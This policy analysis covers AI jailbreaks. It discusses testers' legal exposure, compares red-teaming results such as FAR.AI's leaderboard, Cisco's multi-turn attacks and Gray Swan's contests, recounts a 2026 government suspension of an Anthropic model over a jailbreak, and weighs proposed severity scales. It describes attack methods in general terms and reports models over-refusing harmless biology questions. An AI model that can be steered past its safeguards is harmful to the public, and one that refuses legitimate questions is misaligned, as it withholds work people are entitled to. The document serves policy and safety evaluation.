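In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, if the speaker intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The most natural reading of the law doesn't cover a general jailbreak prompt, because the prompt contains no information about making a weapon. Someone who posts it publicly also usually lacks the required intention or knowledge. The legal risk would be much greater for someone who sent the prompt to a person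 they knew was building a bomb, or who published the chatbot's bomb instructions and urged readers to use them. Prosecutors might then also use the laws on aiding a crime or supporting terrorists.

Britain's law is stricter about what people may keep. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature is designed to give practical help to terrorists, and excluded information with everyday uses. A prompt that gets a chatbot to swear, write violent fiction and explain explosives has other uses, so it is probably outside section 58. A prompt written specifically to obtain bomb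 instructions is a harder case, even if it includes no instructions, and no court seems to have decided one.

The chatbot's answers pose a more obvious legal risk to a British tester than the prompt does. Having a full set of bomb instructions on a laptop could come within section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, even if the tester never publishes them. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes journalism and academic research. A hobbyist would have to persuade a jury that testing chatbots at home is also a reasonable excuse. Publishing the instructions could also breach section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which covers the distribution of terrorist publications.

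China's rules are the most likely to cover a jailbreak prompt that contains no weapons information, because they restrict the disclosure of security flaws rather than of weapons information. Regulations in force since September 2021 forbid people to publish a security flaw in a network product before the provider has a remedy. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must first assess it with the provider and report to the authorities. The regulations also ban the release of tools made specifically to exploit flaws, and forbid people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider.

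It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw under these regulations, which officials wrote for ordinary hardware and software. If it does, a researcher in China who posted a working prompt for a Chinese chatbot would break the rules even if the prompt only made the chatbot tell rude jokes. She could report it to the chatbot's provider, but sending it to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC might also be a breach. If a jailbreak worked on both Chinese and American models, it would therefore be hard for her to report it to everyone affected.

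## Whether safeguards can be made to hold

A law can fairly demand more of providers if good safeguards stop nearly all jailbreaks than if every safeguard fails when attacked. The 2026 tests partly support both possibilities. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and jailbroke two of them hundreds of times and the other two not at all. But in a contest that November, people jailbroke every model at least occasionally.

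### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in June and July 2026. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

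They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it succeeded on at least half. An attack counted as universal if it eventually succeeded on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests, or 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
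|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The averages of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first one. For the four domains other than biology, this was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

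In biology, by contrast, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The expert had found ten on Grok 4.3, the previous version, but found none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. SpaceXAI was evidently able to improve its safeguards in one domain, which makes it harder to argue that it could not have improved the others.

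The test has two limitations that matter for a legal duty. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate or would have helped anyone, so the figure of 448 counts ways past Grok's safeguards and does not show how many would help someone build a weapon. They also did not score the models on harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. In July, Fable 5 was still blocking almost all biology questions, so its clean record in biology is weak evidence that a provider can block attackers without also blocking students.

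### What finding no jailbreaks can show

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all the random attacks FAR.AI could have generated would work on Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so after 1,000 failures a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such attacks work. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

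FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks. If the success rate were at the 0.3% limit, more than 300,000 of those attacks would work. Finding no working jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts is consistent with that many existing, but also with none existing.

FAR.AI used the same rule to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak on either of the stronger models would cost more than $14,200 on average, though a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

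The limit also applies only to attacks generated in the same way. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because they cost too much to run at this scale, although Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. The 500 expert attacks do not extend the limit either, because the tester chose them for their promise rather than at random.

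"None" also means only that no jailbreak met the threshold. A prompt that worked on a third of the requests would not have counted, even though it could give an attacker the one answer he wanted. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. If they missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have appeared to work on about 69% and missed the threshold. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of unsuccessful answers as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

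### Attackers who keep trying

Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that the conversational attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% in conversations, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. But the rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%, so a provider cannot safely infer one result from the other.

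Journalists have since linked the 88% figure to biological weapons. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put an 88% success rate in the headline. That number matches Cisco's May result for Grok 4.1 Fast, which was not one of the three chatbots. The May test is good evidence that persistence helps attackers, but it does not show that 88% of attempts to get weapons instructions succeed, because it also covered hate speech and profanity and used models without the filters that a finished product may have.

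Results for newer models come from Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. The chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that November, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

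If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. However, a provider may notice the pattern and close the account first. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

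Gray Swan also runs public contests. In its November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, so safeguards that a skilled tester can defeat may still stop most people.

Gray Swan does private testing for AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control (Gray Swan (2026)). The November results offer some reassurance, since Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 new benchmarks, came last.

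Both models that held in FAR.AI's test have had jailbreaks reported elsewhere. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 over one. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a secondhand Russian account, says the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol. That would fit the Institute's earlier statement that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but a secondhand account is weak evidence for a claim this specific. Neither report would contradict FAR.AI's result, because a skilled team can find attacks that were not in FAR.AI's sample.

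### How safeguards improved, and at what cost

The best safeguards now take much more effort to defeat. The AI Security Institute reported in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it compares only two models, and seven hours is still a day's work for an expert.

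Anthropic's trials of its classifiers, published in early 2025, show that such improvements can make a model refuse more harmless requests and use more computing power. In the first trial, held in 2024, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 4.4%, compared with 86% for the unprotected model. The lighter version refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' ordinary requests than the unprotected model did, and used 23.7% more computing power. When Anthropic invited the public to attack it in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels within about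 a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on a public model in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute both companies' strong results in 2026 to more than a year of work on such layers. That is plausible, but they tested the finished products from outside and could not measure how much each layer contributed.

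A provider can sometimes reduce over-blocking without answering more of the risky questions. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports repeated tests of the same models on 542 biology questions. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless or borderline questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it continued to refuse about 99% of the hazardous ones. It still declined more than four in ten of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. SecureBio didn't use jailbreaks, so these results don't show whether the relaxed safeguards became easier to get around.

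One layer of safeguards can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, because another layer still blocks the dangerous output. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested several versions on requests for help in evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the full safeguards on, every version refused these requests. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier models had refused them all. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only with the full safeguards on would have missed the problem, and a jailbreak that got past the classifiers would then have met almost no resistance from the model.

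### Why the tests give such different results

The three main jailbreak tests measured different things, so nobody can rank all the models on a single scale.

| Test | Attacks | What counted as a success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Fixed attacks, assembled at random or by one expert | One attack working on at least 75% of a domain's requests | 0 to 448 universal jailbreaks |
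| Conley and Chang | Conversations in which the attacker could adapt | The attacker's aim met in one attempt | 7.89% to 88.30% of attempts |
| Gray Swan's November contest | Whatever 4,508 people thought of | One break in one attempt | 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts |

A model with no universal jailbreaks could still fail in 2% of attempts if many prompts each worked on a few requests. These failures would be very useful to someone who needed only one answer, but less useful to someone who needed help with every step of a long project.

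An attack's chance of success also depends on the subject of the request. Across all of Cisco's models, conversational attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on requests about murder and 3.7% on requests about bomb threats, although each figure rests on fewer than 80 attempts. An average over many subjects can therefore hide good protection on the most serious ones. The attacker's skill made a similarly large difference in FAR.AI's test, where 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks.

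A model's name does not fully identify what someone tested. When Cisco turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the success rate of conversational attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. Providers also change safeguards after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of SecureBio's hazardous questions in one test and 74% in a later one, and the increase came mostly from new blocks outside the model. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% within roughly a month. FAR.AI's July result for Gemini may therefore understate how well Google's current safeguards work, and a good result for Grok could become outdated just as quickly.

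### Whether "state of the art" can be a legal standard

These results make it hard to justify a strict outcome duty that providers must never break, since every model in Gray Swan's contest failed at least occasionally. They are more encouraging for a process duty. The gap between 448 universal jailbreaks and none shows that some companies have much better safeguards than others, so a regulator can compare a weak provider with stronger ones.

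FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards asks providers to defend against a list of common jailbreaks and combinations of them. None that an attacker could readily find should reliably produce usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that more than one company already uses. FAR.AI says that a model that fails the standard has safeguards behind the state of the art, though passing does not prove that a model is secure.

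FAR.AI defines "state of the art" more modestly than the EU's Code of Practice, which defines it as going beyond best practice. FAR.AI's definition would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check what competitors already do, but it puts less pressure on the leading companies.

Either version needs a test that a company can challenge. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warns that informal collections of jailbreaks are hard to reproduce and to defend to auditors and regulators. It has proposed assigning each single-message attack to exactly one of a fixed set of categories, so that different testers can show they tested the same types of attack. It has not yet published a benchmark based on this method.

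A legal test would also have to be partly secret. If a company knew the exact prompts, it could train its model to refuse those and little else. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for a similar reason, but a company facing a fine could fairly object to evidence it wasn't allowed to see. A regulator could publish the categories and the pass mark, draw new prompts for each test, and afterwards show the company the ones that succeeded. It should also set a limit on wrongful refusals, which China's standard includes but FAR.AI's doesn't.

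*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI services. That would be a sensible first use, because an agency can choose another supplier based on one imperfect test, whereas a regulator needs more certainty to impose a large fine. Grading errors can't explain the large difference between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could easily decide the result for a model with one or two universal jailbreaks. Because safeguards change, any pass should apply to a particular version on a particular date, with further tests after important changes.

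### Whether failing against public techniques shows carelessness

FAR.AI argues that "reasonable investment" would have prevented the failures it found. There is a good case for this, since most of the building blocks were public, two competitors withstood every combination in the sample, and a company with similar software could have found its own weaknesses for a few hundred dollars. In a negligence claim, such evidence could help show that a provider had not taken reasonable care.

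The attacks were more complex than "public" suggests. FAR.AI usually adapted the published methods, because it expected providers to have blocked the exact originals, and it developed a few building blocks itself. No company can test all of the more than 100 million combinations, so a single failure would be poor evidence of carelessness, but hundreds are much better evidence because ordinary testing should have found some of them.

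A provider could still offer a reasonable explanation by showing that it had chosen to refuse fewer harmless requests, or that its model was too weak for the answers to be dangerous. A supporter of the narrow duty would accept a weak model as an explanation, but FAR.AI's results can't show whether a model was too weak, because nobody checked whether the answers would work. Claimants would need a chemist or a security specialist to examine the answers. Wanting to refuse fewer harmless requests would be a less convincing explanation if a competitor had blocked the same attacks and answered just as many harmless questions. SecureBio's paired scores begin to make that comparison possible for biology.

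Open-weight models are the hardest case for a standard based on what the best companies do. All the models in FAR.AI's comparison were closed, and much of the protection FAR.AI recommends works only while the provider runs the model. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of its harmful test requests. If the law required every developer to match the protection of the best closed models, it would in effect forbid the release of highly capable open-weight ones. Legislators who want that result should decide on it openly, after weighing what researchers and small companies would lose, rather than let it happen as a side effect of requiring the "state of the art".

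## How serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts

Every leading model can sometimes be jailbroken, so a government that stopped a model after each jailbreak would soon stop them all. It has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts. In June 2026, the United States made that decision in less than a day, without a published standard, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

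### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic considers the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The organisations it trusted with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, were partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has the fullest account of how the government came to intervene, mostly from anonymous sources. Much of the rest comes from Anthropic's own posts.

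| When (Eastern time) | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, having told the government the date several times without hearing an objection | Anthropic for the release, a source close to the company for the notice |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon gives officials a report on a jailbreak of Fable 5; at least five other companies call officials that evening or the next morning | Sources who spoke to Axios |
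| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations | Anthropic |
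| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | Anthropic |

The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

An export control was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, and if it had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw the controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem. Officials approved the version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations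 four days before they let the public have the safer one, which suggests that they also cared a good deal about who had access.

The accounts of 12 June conflict on how much Anthropic knew. Its source told Axios that the 90-minute demand came with no details of the threat, and Anthropic says the letter had none either. But a person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, which would have required knowing roughly what it was. In its statement that day, Anthropic acknowledged receiving verbal evidence and reviewing a report it believed had led to the order. By then the company seems to have understood the complaint, though not from anything the government had written.

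It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before telling officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons to want Fable 5 to succeed. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon does not seem to have published the report, so the public knows its contents mainly from Anthropic.

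Anthropic's description changed over those weeks. On 12 June it wrote of a few minor, already known flaws and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its problems. That statement did not mention exploit code, and Windows Report described the company as maintaining that its safeguards had prevented the researchers from generating a working exploit. Anthropic disclosed the demonstration code in its 30 June post. The difference matters because, under its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic treats developing exploits as much riskier than finding flaws that other tools can find.

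Anthropic's main defence is that the answers gave an attacker nothing new. It tested weaker models on the same tasks and reported that many, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

If those tests were fair, the jailbreak added no uplift. But Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the number of attempts each model needed. The prompts matter because a weak model that is shown the right few lines of code can look as good as a strong one that found them unaided. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a replication.

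Anthropic is the only source for several other facts in its favour. It says that its own staff and testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's model card, the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Confirmation from CAISI itself would be useful, since the order came from the same department.

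The fix fits Anthropic's account fairly well. Tom's Hardware notes that the new classifier detects the request but doesn't change the model's abilities, so Fable 5 could still find the flaws if the request reached it. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws and write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's tests. If that account is right, attackers can still do almost everything they could before the change that ended the suspension.

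### Whether the suspension was justified

The officials' argument depends on the abilities of the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, a proven way past them is serious even when the first demonstration is mild, because the next user may ask for something worse. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the jailbreak a "safety issue" for Anthropic to remedy and said he hoped Fable would then return to general release.

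Officials also had little time and several warnings. The administration called the report's source a "highly credible trusted partner", other companies were calling, and Anthropic would not pause. The person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or suspend access. This is a reasonable case for a short pause while someone checked what the technique could do.

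Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That overstates the officials' position, because they meant the standard only for models at Mythos's level or above. But the standard would cover more new models as more companies reach that level.

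An earlier case supports the officials' description of their own standard. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic classifies universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind, yet no American export order followed. The government later acted against a narrower bypass of a more capable model, so it evidently wasn't judging jailbreaks by how many requests they unlocked.

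Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and a model that refused them would be useless for defence. As a respected outsider, she provides the closest thing to independent confirmation of Anthropic's account, but she did not test the model.

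Two weeks after the order, CNAS called the jailbreak's severity contested and took no side. It objected that the government had no process for settling the question.

The government has published very little that would settle this question. The public record is mainly posts on X by Sacks and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and remarks by unnamed officials. No technical account of the danger seems to have appeared, nor any explanation of which fact changed between 12 and 30 June.

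On the public evidence, the Amazon demonstration looks minor. The alarm of 11 June could still have been reasonable, but the jailbreak alone is hard to accept as the reason for an 18-day order, because testing a few weaker models on the same code takes days at most. Some of the time was probably spent on other matters. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement that followed weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department, and Anthropic promised the government much more than a classifier.

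### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Software security has long had such a measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the draft as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago.

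A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could tell which parts work.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
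- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, the first in hacking and the second in handling language models. For example, a jailbreak that only a patient specialist in prompting could reproduce might still produce something no hacker could write.

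The grader adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the grader doesn't score the other axes. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which graders may raise if, for example, one output is alarming in itself, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

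Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain is high and the grader goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this flaw, breadth adds nothing to the sum. The grader could still raise the final level, because Anthropic gives a new and critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that is alarming in itself.

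Every scanner on the market now detects the same flaw, so a model that finds it today provides no capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and its safeguards have failed just as badly. A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and it does not measure how well a safeguard worked.

The Amazon jailbreak would apparently also score CJS-0 on this scale, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were fair. An official who believed the same technique could have drawn out more of Mythos's abilities would score it higher. Both sides can use the scale to decide what to test, which is an improvement on June, but Anthropic wrote it right after a dispute it had good reason to want to win.

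### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware. Kumari adds that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Anthropic helped found the Forum, and the two schemes are very similar.

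The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3, but groups them into severity (capability gain and capability scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery). It then combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical.

| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Attacks about as capable as the model could manage without safeguards |
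| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The provider's policies and ordinary security ratings apply |
| Greatest breadth or scope | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | The technique works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Limits on the result | Graders may raise the level but not lower it | Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling |

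Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy these attacks on the black market, so a jailbroken chatbot that offers an equivalent one doesn't increase their capabilities. The score would rise if the chatbot could mount a better attack than any on sale.

The two schemes differ most in how they define the top score for capability gain. Anthropic sets it against what experts can do, and the Forum sets it against what the same model could do with its safeguards off. The Forum's version is easier to test, because a developer can run both versions of the model and compare them. It works less well for a weak model. A jailbreak might remove all the model's safeguards, which suggests a score of 3, but offer nothing that free tools don't, which is the definition of a 0. Such a jailbreak should presumably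 score 0, since the Forum's scheme is meant to grade only help beyond what attackers can get elsewhere.

The ceiling is the Forum's best addition. Suppose a scale simply added four scores of 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gave attackers everything the unprotected model could do, but that only a skilled and wealthy team could find and use, would get 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. A trick that anyone could look up and use, but that made one minor task only slightly easier, would get 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 7. The trick would rank higher, even though the first jailbreak might interest a hostile government. A ceiling based on capability gain can prevent this. Anthropic's scale also adds its scores, and graders using it could correct such a result only by raising the level of the more dangerous jailbreak.

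### Who sets the baseline

Both schemes depend on capability gain, so whoever judges what attackers could already do without the jailbreak has the most influence over the result. That will usually be the developer, which has the model, the jailbreak and the staff to run the comparison, but also the most to lose from a high rating.

The industry has not agreed on what baseline to compare jailbreaks with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question that might benefit from common practice. Both rating schemes now compare a jailbreak with whatever exists on the day of the assessment, including rival AI models.

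By contrast, the exclusion for public information in California's SB 53 doesn't count a rival chatbot as a public source. The result for the Log4Shell example is the same under either test, because ordinary scanners can now find that flaw. The result might differ in the Amazon case, because Anthropic published comparisons only with other AI models. A regulator who followed California's approach would want to know whether a conventional scanner could have found the same vulnerabilities.

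A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair a jailbreak, because blocking an answer achieves little if an attacker can get it from another model the same day. But it matters whether the other model gives the answer freely or has safeguards that the attacker must also bypass. Anthropic says it needed no bypass for the public models it tried.

The same baseline is a poor measure of public safety. When a company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, the measured severity of jailbreaks of other models can immediately drop to zero, even though attackers as a group can now do more. A government would therefore also need a fixed baseline, like those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological weapons.

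CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than developers, grade jailbreaks. The agencies would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. That would have answered the main factual question about Fable 5. The agencies would also authorise public disclosure, which might not seem much of an improvement to people who find jailbreaks and distrust companies.

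### Whether publicity should raise a score

A jailbreak is rated less serious once the information it reveals is public. For example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell became harmless once everyone knew about that vulnerability. But when the jailbreak itself becomes widely known, its discoverability score goes up, because more attackers can use it.

That second effect is sensible for a security team with ten jailbreaks to repair, since a jailbreak posted on X should usually be fixed before one in a sealed report. The effect is harder to defend as a reason for stopping a model. If a government acted above a fixed combined score, a finder could push a jailbreak over the threshold just by posting it, and a company could keep one under the threshold by paying the finder to stay quiet, without repairing anything.

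Severity and likelihood scores are more useful to a government when they are kept separate than when they are combined. If a jailbreak has a high severity score but a low likelihood score, officials have some time to test it and wait for a fix. The government may not need to act on one with low severity and high likelihood.

CNAS also includes publicity among its four axes, but it distinguishes a published technique, which takes some ability to apply, from a published prompt, which anyone can paste. Another axis, which has no direct equivalent in the two industry schemes, measures whether a jailbreak works for only a single answer, through a whole conversation, or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. For an attacker who wants a model to break into a network over several hours, how long the jailbreak lasts could matter more than how many separate questions it unlocks.

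### Why the scales leave out biology and chemistry

Both industry schemes cover only cyber jailbreaks. The timing partly explains this, since the dispute over Fable 5 concerned hacking. Cyber risks are also unusual because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders when managing these risks, and a defender who learns of a flaw can fix it before an attacker exploits it. A rating that ignores jailbreaks that add no capability protects this defensive work.

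Measurement is probably the larger obstacle. A tester can check whether an answer about software adds anything by giving the same code to a weaker model and running the result. The equivalent for a pathogen is a laboratory trial of uplift, which takes weeks and may still be inconclusive. Graders would therefore have to rely on expert opinion for the score that determines the rest of the rating. A public list of worked examples would make the scale much easier to apply consistently, but it could also reveal which biological answers are valuable.

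One existing scale covers chemical and biological threats. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores the amount of prohibited content in a model's answer from 0 to 100 and combines such scores into a rating from 0 to 10. The scale doesn't measure uplift, so it needs no baseline. A full and accurate answer copied from a textbook could therefore score higher than a short hint that solved an expert's last problem.

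The US government has no agreed scale for rating the kind of jailbreak that could do the most damage. If Amazon's report had been about a virus, officials would have had even less basis for judging how serious the jailbreak was, and a stronger reason to act without waiting.

### The executive order and testing before release

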